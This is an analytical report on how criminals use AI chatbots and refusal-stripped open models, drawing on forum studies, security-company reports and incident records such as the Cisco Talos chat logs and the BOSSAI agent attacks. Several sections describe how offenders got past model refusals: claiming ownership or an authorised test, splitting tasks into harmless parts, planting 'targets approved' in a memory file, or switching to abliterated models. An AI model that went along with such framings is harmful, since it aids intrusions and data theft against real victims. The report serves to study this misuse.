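The premium would measure the weakest safeguard among the models available to buyers. Even if developers of closed models blocked every jailbreak, unrestricted phishing emails would cost almost nothing as long as a free stripped model could write them. The premium is more likely to rise for difficult intrusions, where closed models keep some advantage. Researchers would learn more from separate prices for different tasks than from the price of a general chatbot.

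The WormGPT prices are unsuitable for this purpose. They fell by more than half between 2023 and WormGPT 4, but at least three products used the name, and AI companies also cut the price of ordinary access over those years. Trellix describes access without extra filters as a premium feature that criminals will pay for, but the reseller in its example charges 65 per cent less than the official price. The discount probably reflects how the reseller obtained the access, and is not evidence that criminals pay extra to avoid filters.

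### Is the market growing?

Security companies say the trade is growing rapidly. In June 2026, Cynthia Kaiser of Halcyon, which sells protection against ransomware, reported the sharpest growth. Her team analysed about 4,000 entries from messaging channels, forums and markets. According to Muncaster, posts mentioning AI-powered tools rose from 38 in December 2025 to 1,486 in February 2026.

The number of posts doesn't measure sales, and a seller with an automated account can repeat one advert hundreds of times. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* describes heavy spamming in the channels where these offers are concentrated. The increase would also be weak evidence of growth if Halcyon had collected more posts of every kind in February than in December. These offers' share of all posts, or the number of distinct sellers, would be a better measure of growth.

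Halcyon's account of what the sellers offer is more useful. Kaiser said most of the AI services were stolen or jailbroken, which fits the evidence that most of this trade depends on legitimate companies' models. Her figures also cover fake voices and videos, so only part of the increase concerns chatbots. CSO Online (2026) reports that Halcyon found several operators using the WormGPT name, some of whom take payment and provide nothing. A rise in adverts from such sellers would mean more fraud against criminals.

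Rapid7, which also sells security products, is more careful. It says criminal demand for AI is real and sellers increasingly offer subscriptions and customer support. But it calls the market volatile and prone to hype, and warns that many services are short-lived, deceptive or public models sold at inflated prices. It doesn't count customers or sales, so its evidence of growth is mostly how sellers present their products. Subscription plans and a polished website are easy to produce, particularly with AI, and the leaked service shows that the product behind them may amount to little.

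Trellix goes further and says criminals are actively using the services it found. Its evidence is mostly adverts, sellers' own demonstrations and buyers' interest on forums, and the same report recommends Trellix's own AI product as a defence. ThreatDown, which SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) identifies as the business security arm of Malwarebytes, has a similar commercial interest. ThreatDown's main finding about Kriminal is still solid, because it rests on code that other researchers could check.

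Positive Technologies' evidence deserves more weight than a count of posts, because it comes from source code and user numbers instead of adverts, and because the company published a finding that makes the threat look smaller even though it sells security too. But the evidence covers only one service, and operators who let their source code leak may be less competent than the rest.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Adverts can multiply quickly even when few people pay, because a new service needs little more than a website, a set of instructions and an account with an AI company. Rapid7's broader claim, that criminals increasingly use AI for routine work such as translation and drafting, could also be true even if there is little demand for special criminal models. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* reports that most offenders prefer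 to misuse existing models, which they find cheaper, faster and more reliable.

The market could shrink as the use of stripped models grows. Flashpoint reports that individual offenders increasingly run automated tools on their own machines and have less need of outside services. An offender who replaces a $50 subscription with a free stripped model is no longer a customer but may be committing just as much crime.

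## What offenders say about AI on underground forums

An offender who runs a free model at home does not appear in sales records, but he may ask others how to install it, recommend it or complain about it. Underground forums, where offenders trade tools, services and advice online, hold years of such conversations. Hughes and colleagues conducted the most thorough study of what forum users say about AI, and found plenty of interest but very little sign that AI had given novices new criminal skills. This evidence is fairly convincing for novices on open forums, but much less so for skilled offenders with refusal-stripped models, who have little reason to discuss them there.

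### Searching 175,290 threads

The posts come from CrimeBB, a database at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre that holds more than 100 million posts copied from forums. Some forums cover cybercrime in general, and others specialise in stolen accounts, cheating at video games, romance scams or easy money. Hughes and colleagues searched for 13 terms, including "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept the whole thread if any post matched. This gave them 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. A revised version of the paper extended the search to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290.

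These totals overstate how much people discussed AI, since a word like "model" appears in threads about almost anything. The extension added about 11,000 threads a month, four times the earlier rate, but that increase may reflect growth in the database rather than in discussion of AI.

To find the main subjects, the researchers used a topic model, software that groups texts with similar meanings. It sorted the first set of threads into 122 topics, 11 of them about AI. As a check, they looked at six boards that one site had set aside for AI. The model had not assigned 43.7 per cent of the threads there to any topic. It also needed at least ten similar threads to form a topic, so it would tend to miss new subjects and could easily have missed a handful of threads about stripping refusals.

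The main findings therefore come from reading threads. The researchers drew 300 threads at random across forums and dates, and another 300 at random across the topics. They also used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to search all 97,895 threads for discussions of using AI for coding or hacking. This search added 2,603 threads, for a total of 3,203.

About 80 per cent of the threads the model selected were relevant, but its detailed labels were almost all wrong. It labelled 106 threads as accounts of AI helping someone to overcome a barrier, which would have been valuable evidence of uplift if the labels had been reliable. The researchers' initial trial on 100 threads had not exposed the problem because fewer than five received this label or the one for a change in working methods. In the end, they treated the 2,603 threads as a single group.

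The classifier still supplied 81 per cent of the reading sample. The discussions it selected were longer than the others and mostly about coding, while the random samples showed that other uses were far more common. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions, which should have corrected some of the imbalance but produced general impressions, not counts. The findings for 2026 come from a separate sample of 575 threads. The University of Edinburgh's press statement about the study, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, refers to a dataset of 100 million posts, but people read only a small fraction of those.

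### Much curiosity about criminal chatbots

Hughes and colleagues use the name "Dark AI" for chatbots that sellers advertise for crime. Adverts for new ones appeared on most major forums until late 2024. Other users mostly asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking, or posted chats in which the bot discussed something illegal, usually in very general terms. Many reviewers did not find the products particularly useful, and some complained that it took an expert to make the code work.

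The researchers found no significant evidence that anyone had successfully used these chatbots to learn about crime, or that beginners had used them to build a working tool. Even the people who claimed to have developed one told a forum that a jailbroken ChatGPT would work as well or better. Discussion of such products has declined since early 2024.

Part of the appeal of criminal chatbots seems to have been social. Hughes and colleagues compare trying one to installing an operating system made for hackers, which makes a newcomer feel part of the group but does little for his criminal career. They also argue that newcomers value the company and status they get from learning alongside others. If so, a chatbot that answers every question replaces only part of what a forum offers a novice.

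In its 2026 report *Dark AI*, the Russian security company BI.ZONE says it tested the most popular uncensored models and found that none could produce a finished hacking tool. The best scripts had a sound structure but broken or incomplete parts, and the worst did not run. An experienced programmer could repair such a script and save some time, but a novice would be unable to fix it. BI.ZONE does not name the models it tested, so they may not have included the strongest open models.

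A smaller study that covered more exclusive forums reached similar conclusions. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) draws on 163 threads containing 2,264 messages from 21 forums, including some that admit members only by invitation or after vetting. The researchers selected these from 12,707 threads from January to July 2025, which they found using an AI search tool from Flare, a security company where Paquette works.

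The threads mentioned 27 criminal AI products, 21 of them only once or twice. Experienced users dismissed several as scams or as jailbroken versions of ordinary chatbots. Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity", with a small group of innovators and many people unsure whether to follow them. But they left out threads about making pornography or fake sexual pictures of real people, so their conclusion does not cover those uses.

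### What forum users say about open models

As interest in criminal chatbots faded, forum users talked more about jailbreaking mainstream ones. They had early successes, but Hughes and colleagues found that after late 2024 users complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. Some users then began sharing jailbreaks for offline open models, which developers cannot patch. But users generally found these models much worse and slower than commercial ones, and more demanding of hardware.

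These users were jailbreaking open models, although other people had already published stripped versions that needed no jailbreak. The study does not separate jailbroken models from stripped ones, so its conclusion about offline models is not specific to stripped models. Stripped versions would have saved these users the trouble of jailbreaking, but would not have been faster or more capable.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards on mainstream models are useful even though people can get around them, because the extra effort and cost make it harder for novices to use the models for crime on a large scale. As further evidence, they note that people pay for fake nude pictures, which one seller offered for $1 each in 2023.

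The complaints are good evidence that safeguards get in the way, because users gain nothing by inventing them. But the complaints probably overstate the effect, since anyone with a working jailbreak has a reason to keep it secret. The University of Edinburgh goes beyond the evidence when it describes safeguards as having significant effects in reducing harm. The researchers observed users' frustration, but nobody measured how many crimes the safeguards prevented.

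The benefit also depends on how good the alternatives are, because an offender who can switch to a nearly equal open model loses little. Many complaints about offline models date from 2025 or earlier, before the release of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so they are a poor guide to today's best open models. They may still apply to the models a novice can run at home.

Dupont and colleagues found similar disagreements about whether open models were worth the trouble. Of the 61 threads that discussed legal AI products, 32 mentioned ChatGPT, 17 DeepSeek, six Llama and five Mistral. People can also use DeepSeek through its website, so not all 17 threads concern local copies. Users liked open models partly for their cost, but mainly because they had fewer restrictions and offered more privacy. One user recommended running DeepSeek offline for these reasons. Another told people to stop suggesting local models,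 because a gaming computer would never give them even 1 per cent of what a commercial service could.

One user on Dread, a large dark-web forum, offered $120 an hour for help finding and installing AI models that would answer "non-legal" questions. He did not want models available only through a website. Two people offered to help. A single post proves little, but it fits the evidence from hobby software that installing a model can be harder than finding one.

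Hughes and colleagues charted mentions of ChatGPT, Claude, Codex, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity over time. Offenders mostly use these products through a company's service, so the chart cannot show whether interest in open models has grown. If a forum had moved almost entirely to Qwen, an open model, the chart would show at most a fall in mentions of the other products.

The security company ReliaQuest, in its mid-2026 forum review, describes a growing preference for uncensored open models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. Users accept weaker performance in exchange for privacy, predictable behaviour and no risk of a provider closing their account. Some forums have whole threads that rank uncensored models. This is the clearest forum evidence that offenders are taking up stripped models, but ReliaQuest gives only examples, with no count of users or posts.

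BI.ZONE counted more than 7,400 underground posts about AI. Over 77 per cent concerned ways around the restrictions on public models, and 22 per cent (about 1,600) concerned uncensored models. About 70 per cent of the uncensored products were open models fine-tuned to produce malicious content, and the rest were public models with a ready-made jailbreak. Closed models were much more common among the paid services that researchers have managed to inspect. Both findings can be true, because BI.ZONE includes free models. BI.ZONE does not explain how it identified the model behind each product, so its 70 per cent figure may partly repeat sellers' claims.

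Some offenders will apparently pay a lot for a less restricted closed model. AI companies run programmes that give vetted security teams more freedom to use their models for hacking work. ReliaQuest found a seller offering accounts in these programmes for $140, and later for $600, and a user who claimed to have paid $500 for one. It could not verify the offers. But if offenders are paying these prices while stripped models are free, they must expect the closed models to be considerably better for at least some of their work.

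### Coding help for people who can already code

Users' most convincing reports of benefit involved ordinary programming. One had spent an hour trying ten scripts for downloading email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Most of these successes came from day jobs and hobbies, not crime. Several users warned that a beginner would not know which part of a program had broken or what to ask the model to fix.

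Forum users were less receptive to attempts to write malware with AI. When one user explained how he had used DeepSeek to disguise a known malicious program from antivirus software, another replied that if this was the next generation of malware, a security analyst could finish the day's work in an hour. In the material up to the end of 2025, Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new security flaw or meaningfully improve an attack.

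Even users who say AI saves them time may be wrong. Hughes and colleagues cite an experiment from early 2025 in which experienced programmers expected AI to speed them up but took 19 per cent longer with it. Coding models have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown may not hold for current models, but the experiment is still a reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

From January 2026, forum users began using Claude for coding on a large scale, at about the same time as legitimate programmers. They used it mostly to write the general software that an illegal business needs. Beginners complained that they could not get useful results from it, and more people ended up with AI-written projects that were hard to maintain. Others announced that they had finished a program, then complained that they could not make money from it. In one thread that the researchers call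 typical, people discussed doing low-paid manual work to supplement their income from fraud.

The findings for 2026 changed the study's conclusion somewhat. In the peer-reviewed version, Hughes and colleagues wrote that offenders were not widely using AI to multiply their skills in crime-specific coding. In the revised paper, they accept that coding with AI has become common on the forums but find that only people who already have the skills use it effectively. They still see little sign that it helps novices get started.

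Criminal websites provide some evidence that does not depend on what offenders say. *From Hackers to Founders* (2026), by the security company Radware, reports signs of AI authorship in the code of eight of the 12 hacking websites it examined. Some signs are weak, such as the use of a popular programming framework, but others are much stronger. One site loaded a script from an AI website builder and contained another script to hide the builder's badge. The sites offered text sharing, searches of stolen passwords and temporary phone numbers, most of which an ordinary model would build without refusing.

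### Spam, bots and romance fraud

AI adoption is clearest in schemes that already relied on mass-produced content. Hughes and colleagues found people using AI to fill websites with articles that attract search traffic and advertising money, to write ebooks on fashionable subjects, and to make automated social media accounts look more human. Many of these schemes are closer to spam than to serious crime. Operators still have to edit the output and release it gradually so that platforms do not notice.

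Romance fraudsters use AI to handle more conversations at once or to make a few conversations more convincing. One user, who sold sexual content under a false identity, described answering messages in a cloned voice and occasionally appearing on video with an artificial face. Another had seen people give a local model a profile, pictures and videos and let it reply to messages on its own, though a complicated question would expose it. This is one of the few forum accounts of a local model being used to deceive people. It is unclear whether anyone had removed the model's refusals, but refusals would get in the way of a sexual conversation.

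The extra volume does not always bring much extra money. Some of the small businesses built on AI content make only a few hundred dollars a week. One user guessed that 4,995 out of 5,000 forum members would fail if they copied a method for making money from an artificial influencer. Romance fraudsters complained that potential victims had become more suspicious, and that some now preferred to talk to an openly artificial companion. A few fraudsters had gone back to using real people and mentioned this in their advertising.

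These complaints fit the expectation that victims become harder to fool as they receive more scam messages, so that ten times as many messages would do much less than ten times the harm. But the fraudsters who complain may be the least successful ones, so their accounts don't reliably measure how far earnings have fallen.

### Would real gains have been visible?

Hughes and colleagues take the lack of discussion as a sign of failure, because they would expect major gains from AI to produce guides and a market in tools. Up to the end of 2025, they found almost no AI guides or trade in AI tools for running attack services, managing networks of hijacked computers or moving stolen money. They did find a busy trade in accounts with mainstream AI companies.

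The researchers' evidence on spam complicates their argument. Discussion of automated article writing peaked soon after ChatGPT appeared and then declined steadily. They think people may have stopped discussing the methods once the methods worked. They attribute the decline in discussion of criminal chatbots to disappointment, but either explanation could account for either decline.

Before the decline, spammers shared methods and reported results, while users of criminal chatbots mostly asked for access and complained. Novices need help, so a technique that spreads among them will probably prompt a lot of early discussion about how to use it. The lack of such discussion is decent evidence that criminal chatbots did not transform what novices could do. It is weaker evidence about experts, who can work out a method alone.

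More of a market has appeared in 2026. Hughes and colleagues themselves report growing demand for packaged instructions that teach AI agents a task, and for services such as removing AI companies' watermarks from pictures. Sophos' *AI in the underground*, whose latest examples date from April 2026, describes an increase since January in offers to hire or work with AI specialists. Several of the recruiters were already known for hiring programmers and others for criminal projects. ReliaQuest also found requests for people to build AI call centres and face-swapping software, and some of these requests drew several offers of help.

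An offer to hire is better evidence than an advert for a chatbot because the person posting it expects to spend money, but it shows only that they hope AI will be useful. Sophos gives no figures for the increase and did not test the tools on offer. Some of the sellers' posts deserve little trust. One forum administrator announced a program for hiding malware in almost the same words that someone else had used on the social network X the day before. Sophos found that only a limited number of offenders had built generative AI into their methods for deceiving people.

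The new recruitment suggests that AI has not removed the need for expertise, because an offender who could get everything he wanted by typing a request would not advertise for a specialist. But one specialist can set up a system for many unskilled people to use, as already happens with other criminal services. Anyone judging by novices' forum complaints would then underestimate what novices could do once somebody sold them a finished product.

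Another way to test the argument is to see where AI comes up on a forum. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected 373,024 posts and comments from nine crime-related communities on the forum Dread, from February 2018 to January 2026. They grouped the communities by their role in fraud and searched the posts and comments for 32 AI terms.

| Subject of the communities | Posts and comments | Mentions of AI | Share |
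|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Card data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud techniques and refunds | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| False identity documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Attacks on bank accounts | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Money laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

The banking and laundering groups hardly mention AI, and their small size does not fully explain this. If they had mentioned it as often as the hacking community, there would have been about 67 mentions in the banking group and 117 in the laundering group. Offenders seem to discuss AI mainly as a technical tool, and hardly ever when discussing how to get money out. This fits Hughes and colleagues' view that better code is little help to someone who cannot organise the rest of a crime.

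About 1 per cent of the hacking posts mention AI, and far fewer do elsewhere, so "saturates" is a strong word for Sundriyal and colleagues to use about AI's presence in the communities where people share knowledge. The mentions do suggest real interest in local models. Llama and Ollama (the program for running models at home) both come before Grok and Claude in the paper's list of general-purpose AI terms, which is ordered by frequency. The search left out DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral, so it probably missed some discussion of open models. It would also miss fraudsters who use AI every day but don't mention it.

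There is least reason to expect a visible market for stripped open models, because nobody has to buy them and the instructions are on lawful hobbyist websites. This may be why Lin and colleagues found only 32 forum listings about them. Sophos describes a user recommending a free security-testing assistant on GitHub that runs on a local model. Someone who follows that advice may never need to post about it. Stripped models could therefore be widely used even without paid tools or criminal guides, although novices who got stuck would probably still ask for help somewhere.

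CrimeBB also covers only forums that anyone can join. Closed groups may behave differently, and some forum users may have moved to private channels. Flashpoint reports that more offenders are running AI on their own machines and argues that this has already made their activity harder to see, though it still counted more than 22 million posts about criminal uses of AI in those six months. It doesn't say how many offenders have started running AI locally, and it has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells intelligence from hidden channels.

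Radware reports the opposite, that offenders returned to forums after the messaging service Telegram agreed in September 2024 to give police more user data. Both accounts could be true, for different offenders. Radware also found, using estimates from the web-traffic company Similarweb, that 48 per cent of visitors to one hacking forum used ChatGPT on the same day. This does not show that they used it for crime, and the method cannot detect the use of local models.

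Dupont and colleagues found similar doubts on vetted forums, which partly eases the worry about closed groups. But members of those forums may also hold back their best methods, and some posters are undercover investigators or security researchers. The Dupont study ended in July 2025, before the improvements in coding models that Hughes and colleagues treat as a turning point.

Some uses of AI that are valuable to criminals would leave almost no trace on forums. Rapid7 gives the example of an intruder who steals a large number of documents and uses AI to find the most sensitive ones for blackmail. This requires a capable model, but not a chatbot built for crime. Running the model locally would keep the files out of an AI company's logs, and a group that can already break into a network would probably not need a forum's help to install it.

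## What records of real offences show

Hackers sometimes leave their conversations with AI models on servers that anyone can open. These files are better evidence than forum posts because they show what people asked a model to do, how it answered and sometimes what they stole. Most of the files involve closed models. A few involve refusal-stripped models, but none clearly shows that the attack would have failed without one. The evidence is stronger for abusive images, where investigators have found offenders using altered open models.

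### Chat logs that hackers exposed by mistake

In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, described a collection of AI records from offenders' machines. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini save the user's requests on the computer where they run. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had accidentally exposed these files online, and most of the models they used were closed.

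Cisco Talos calls the collection significant but does not say how many logs it contains or how many people produced them. One case is based on two very long sessions and another on 64 sessions. The study also gives no refusal rate, so it shows how some hackers use AI but not what share of them use open models.

The tasks fell into three groups: writing malicious software, running criminal operations on a larger scale, and looking for security flaws. Some of the people looking for flaws were probably working lawfully. One followed the rules of a company's bug bounty programme and recorded more than 40 findings with a model's help.

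The table covers six of the cases. The last column is a judgement about what each person could have done without AI, because the logs are not enough to determine this.

| Operator | What AI did | Result | Likely alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who apparently controlled nearly 2,000 hijacked televisions | Wrote software for knocking websites offline | Basic version worked, then the model resisted further requests | Rent an attack service |
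| Experienced bulk mailer with little programming skill | Built and ran a mailing system | Persistent faults, and Gmail limited the mail | Hire a programmer |
| French-speaking data thief | Turned published attack code into an automated system | Data from 54 systems, from a list of 9,180 | Adapt the code by hand, more slowly |
| Turkish-speaking cryptocurrency miner | Looked after servers | Up to 582 hijacked machines mining at once | Much the same attack, through default passwords |
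| Portuguese-speaking security tester, possibly working lawfully in part | Ran tools and guessed passwords | About 1.9 million guesses without a login | Run the same free tools |
| Chinese-speaking operator | Explored live-camera websites | Reached recordings without paying, but failed to take over a server | Hire a specialist, or give up |

The cryptocurrency case shows why the presence of AI proves little. The hijacked machines earned money, and the operator used AI throughout his servers, but the recovered conversations do not connect the AI to the mining software.

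AI made the most difference to the bulk mailer, who understood email very well but left nearly all the programming to the model. Even so, much of the model's work was fixing faults it had introduced. Cisco Talos concludes that a hacker's skill largely determines what they get from AI, since novices could build crude tools but not improve them, while experts built sophisticated ones.

### How the hackers dealt with refusals

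The hackers rarely needed clever jailbreaks. Many claimed to own the target or to be taking part in a hacking competition. The bulk mailer's model at first labelled his plan "phishing-adjacent", but stopped objecting when he said that the addresses belonged to former users of his own website. Other hackers split a job into parts that looked harmless. The operators of the Hephaestus system divided their attacks among more than a dozen agents, each with a narrow task, and met few, if any, refusals. They broke into several organisations, mainly in South-East Asia.

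A Russian-speaking fraudster saved a statement in the model's memory file that all his targets were approved, so that he did not have to repeat it. Trend Micro describes a man who is almost certainly the same fraudster and calls his model an "abliterated Gemini". But Gemini is a closed model and he had not edited its weights, so this was a jailbreak. A researcher who counted cases by searching for "abliterated" would wrongly record this one as involving a refusal-stripped model.

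Models sometimes refused. One would not run a published attack against a live website without written permission, but in other sessions the same person got password attacks started with a short claim of ownership. Because safeguards are this inconsistent, many hackers could realistically use a jailbroken closed model instead of a stripped one.

One Spanish-speaking operator set up an agent to look for flaws in small applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram, many of which handle cryptocurrency. His original model refused, and he spent a lot of time trying to persuade it before switching to an "uncensored" model, which did the work quickly. In at least one case the agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users and several hundred wallet records, then prepared a withdrawal, though the account doesn't confirm that any money moved.

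This comes unusually close to a comparison, because the same person gave similar work to both kinds of model. It suggests that the uncensored model gave him uplift over the one he had been using, but it is weaker evidence of marginal uplift, because other hackers in the study got closed models to do comparable work. Cisco Talos does not name the uncensored model, and he may have run it himself or used it through someone else's service.

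### Twelve agents and a supply of stripped models

The clearest case of stripped models in real attacks comes from Taiwan. *BOSSAI*, a November 2026 report by the security company Acronis, describes a system of 12 AI agents that one operator used to target hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The evidence came from his own server. *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the server held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations, his commands and his victims' data.

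He used commercial models to build the system, but they refused to look for security flaws or attack anyone. Chinese open models also refused, and their replies included lectures on the law. He therefore ran abliterated models on his own hardware, and these did almost all the attacking.

The Chinese models' refusals are surprising, since GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, refused none of the hacking tasks in SaferAI's tests. The operator may have used other models, or his requests may have looked more harmful, since a model has more reason to refuse a request to break into a working ambulance system than a test exercise.

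The stripped models were less effective than the commercial ones, and the operator was short of computing power. Acronis found that agents made mistakes and overwhelmed him with output. The agents were instructed not to bother him, and they skipped a Honduran military base because they classified it as outside their task. One scan falsely reported a critical flaw at Taiwan's disaster-response centre.

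Even so, the agents collected data from or got into about 10 organisations in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand. Reyes (2026), in *Lone attacker's AI agents pulled Taipei dispatch records*, adds that they attacked about 15 others without a confirmed break-in. They therefore succeeded against roughly 40 per cent of the organisations they attacked, but this is weak evidence of the models' skill because the openings included a default password and data that a website exposed without a login. In Thailand the agents picked out 489 possible targets at 45 institutions and got data from three universities, using a method hackers have known for decades.

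A competent hacker could have exploited these weaknesses without AI. It is less clear whether this man could have, and he might not have had time to look for them in 11 countries. The stripped models probably made his automated attacks possible, since every other model he tried had refused.

Without the stripped models, his best option may have been to lie more convincingly to a commercial one. Several commercial models asked him to prove that the work was legal, and Acronis does not know how they would have responded to a forged letter of permission. The hackers in the Cisco study often succeeded with less than that. If a forged letter would have worked, he could have used a stronger closed model instead of the stripped ones, and it might have made fewer mistakes.

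Taiwanese prosecutors have since connected BOSSAI to the theft of ambulance dispatch records. 張 (2026), in *駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體*, reports investigators' allegations that three hackers had used the system since April to steal the records. They allegedly sold details of cardiac arrests to undertakers, who could then reach the families before their competitors did. Police searched homes in three areas on 12 and 13 November and seized computers and phones.

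The undertaker at the centre of the case also had a method that needed no AI. According to *非法殯葬業者勾結駭客 AI入侵消防系統截聽救護通訊* (詹, 2026), a report for Taiwan's public broadcaster, he bought radios set to the fire service's channels and listened to the ambulance crews. In September 2025, months before these attacks began, the same broadcaster reported that hackers were supplying undertakers with information from Kaohsiung's emergency-call system. Some of the harm would therefore probably have happened anyway, though stolen records may have been easier to search and sell than radio messages.

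Acronis was highly confident that it had found one person, while the authorities are investigating three. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) notes that nobody has shown the suspects took part in every attack from the BOSSAI server, and no court has convicted them.

### Open software does not mean an open model

Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes a July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government in which AI agents mapped 21 connected government systems, took control of 85 accounts and stole more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. Taiwan's digital ministry said that it had detected the attack and that the attack came from overseas, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

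The programs TechRadar names in its report of the attack, Hermes and OpenClaw, are open-source agents, which can send requests to a closed model. OODA Loop's report of up to eight agents is more plausible than TechRadar's description of "eight open-source AI models", but the number of agents doesn't indicate which model they used.

The models were probably not stripped, because they refused at first. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that the operators got past the refusals by presenting the attack as an authorised security test, much the same trick that worked for the hackers in the Cisco study. The system also caught and discarded seven false findings, whereas BOSSAI's operator had to deal with errors himself. Better models or a better design may explain the difference.

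As with BOSSAI, the agents relied on known weaknesses. CPO Magazine quotes an assessment that lists weak passwords and exposed connections among them, and says defenders could have found and fixed many such problems first. AI probably contributed mainly speed, since a skilled team could have found the same openings.

*Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* describes a more likely case of open-model use. The operator's system, SecFlow, divided work among Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek. The operator ran commands inside the network of a district government in Beijing and gained full control of a university's campus-card database. Companies also offer Qwen and DeepSeek as online services, so the operator may not have run or altered a local copy. It is also unclear which of the three models, if any, was essential.

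Malware can also use an open model while it runs. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LAMEHUG, malware that it linked with moderate confidence to Russian military hackers. LAMEHUG sent requests to an open Qwen model through Hugging Face's online service and received ordinary commands for collecting information and documents. This did not require a refusal-stripped model, and a programmer could have written the commands in advance.

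Finding a malicious program does not always mean that somebody has committed a crime with it. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware called PromptLock, which used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on a local machine. PromptLock turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University.

### What AI companies report

Developers of closed models publish far more cases than anyone else. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases CyberScoop highlights all involved Claude, a closed model, and include Russian-aligned spying on more than 20 organisations, exploits produced by a group of Chinese undergraduates, and breaches linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters.

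CyberScoop also reports Anthropic's conclusion that AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers had over lone criminals. The Cisco study supports a more modest view, since its novices still did much worse than its experts. If Anthropic is right, the change did not depend on stripped models, because offenders used a model with safeguards and company monitoring.

Anthropic separately examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports that 67.3 per cent (about 560) had used AI to write malware, but only 6.5 per cent (about 54) had used it to move through a network after breaking in.

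These percentages depend on what the company can recognise. A request for malware is easier to spot than a request for a fraudulent email that looks like ordinary marketing, so fraud is probably under-represented. The number of accounts may also differ from the number of offenders, because one offender can open several accounts and a gang can share one.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. It concluded that offenders were mostly adding AI to old methods to work faster, and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. This conclusion directly addresses uplift, but OpenAI has an interest in it, and models have since become much better at hacking. Google, which disables accounts that misuse Gemini, describes offenders using AI to develop exploits and malware, research targets and deceive people. These examples show that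 offenders have used AI at many stages of an attack, but not that any stage depended on it.

Security companies sometimes see more of the consequences because they protect the victims. In May 2026 Sophos found a ransomware operator inside a customer's network who was using about 12 AI agents through a commercial coding assistant. Sophos' *AI セキュリティ 2026 年版* (2026) reports that the agents wrote and tested malware designed to get past three security products, producing about 80 modules. The operator then stole data and deployed ransomware. The methods were not new, but the agents cut weeks of repetitive work to days. Ransomware gangs carried out such attacks before AI, so this one might have succeeded without it, but the time saved could lead to more attacks.

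Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined 55 documented cases of AI use in cyberattacks. According to Kommersant, offenders used AI to research targets, write malicious code, work with stolen data and extort victims. In five cases, models acted autonomously or nearly so. But those five include lawful searches for vulnerabilities and tests in which agents escaped and broke into real systems, so attackers ran at most three of them.

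The five autonomous attacks make up 9 per cent of the 55 cases, but this is not an estimate of the share among all AI-assisted attacks. The researchers could count only published cases, and an attack run by agents is much more newsworthy than a fraudster's translated email. Lists like this can also count the same offender twice, for example by treating the offender in the Cisco and Trend Micro reports as two different ones. Tenable attributes seven incidents run by agents to three actors, so even a count of incidents is a poor guide to how many people can carry out such attacks.

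### Why stripped models seldom appear

A local model leaves no records with its developer, so investigators learn which one an offender used only if they seize the computer, the offender exposes it, or the malware contains the model's name.

Unequal detection can greatly skew the published cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 hackers use closed models and another 100 use stripped models at home. AI companies catch and publicise 20 of the first group, while investigators come across the computers of two of the second. The published record then contains 22 cases, and 91 per cent of them involve closed models, although only half the hackers used them.

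| Hackers with closed models | Hackers with local stripped models | Published closed-model cases | Published stripped-model cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 0 or 1 |
| 100 | 500 | 20 | 10 |

The table assumes detection rates of 20 and 2 per cent throughout. Nobody knows the real rates, so a long list of closed-model cases cannot show whether stripped models are rare or common. Mishcon de Reya warns that more sophisticated offenders may choose open models to avoid monitoring. This is plausible, but an absence of records is not evidence that they have.

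Some offenders also divide their work between commercial and stripped models. BOSSAI's operator built his system with commercial models and used stripped ones for the attacks. The commercial providers could have seen him setting up servers and being refused, but not the thefts. A company that closes an account after a refusal may therefore report a failed attempt when the offender has moved elsewhere.

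The Cisco logs avoid part of this bias. They come from offenders' machines, so they can include activity that AI companies missed or chose not to publish, and they cover several companies' products. They also record at least one person switching to an uncensored model, when his original provider would have seen only that he stopped making requests.

But the researchers worked mainly with files that cloud-based coding tools leave behind. An offender who chats with a local model in another program may leave different files or none. Everyone in the collection had also made a security mistake. People who choose a local model for privacy may be more careful, which would make them rarer in such collections than among hackers as a whole.

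Running one's own system can create new ways to be caught, as it did for BOSSAI's operator, whose exposed server looked at first like a badly configured development machine. Someone who runs a small model on a laptop has no such server to expose. Known cases may therefore over-represent ambitious systems with many agents and miss modest uses such as drafting scam messages or sorting stolen files.

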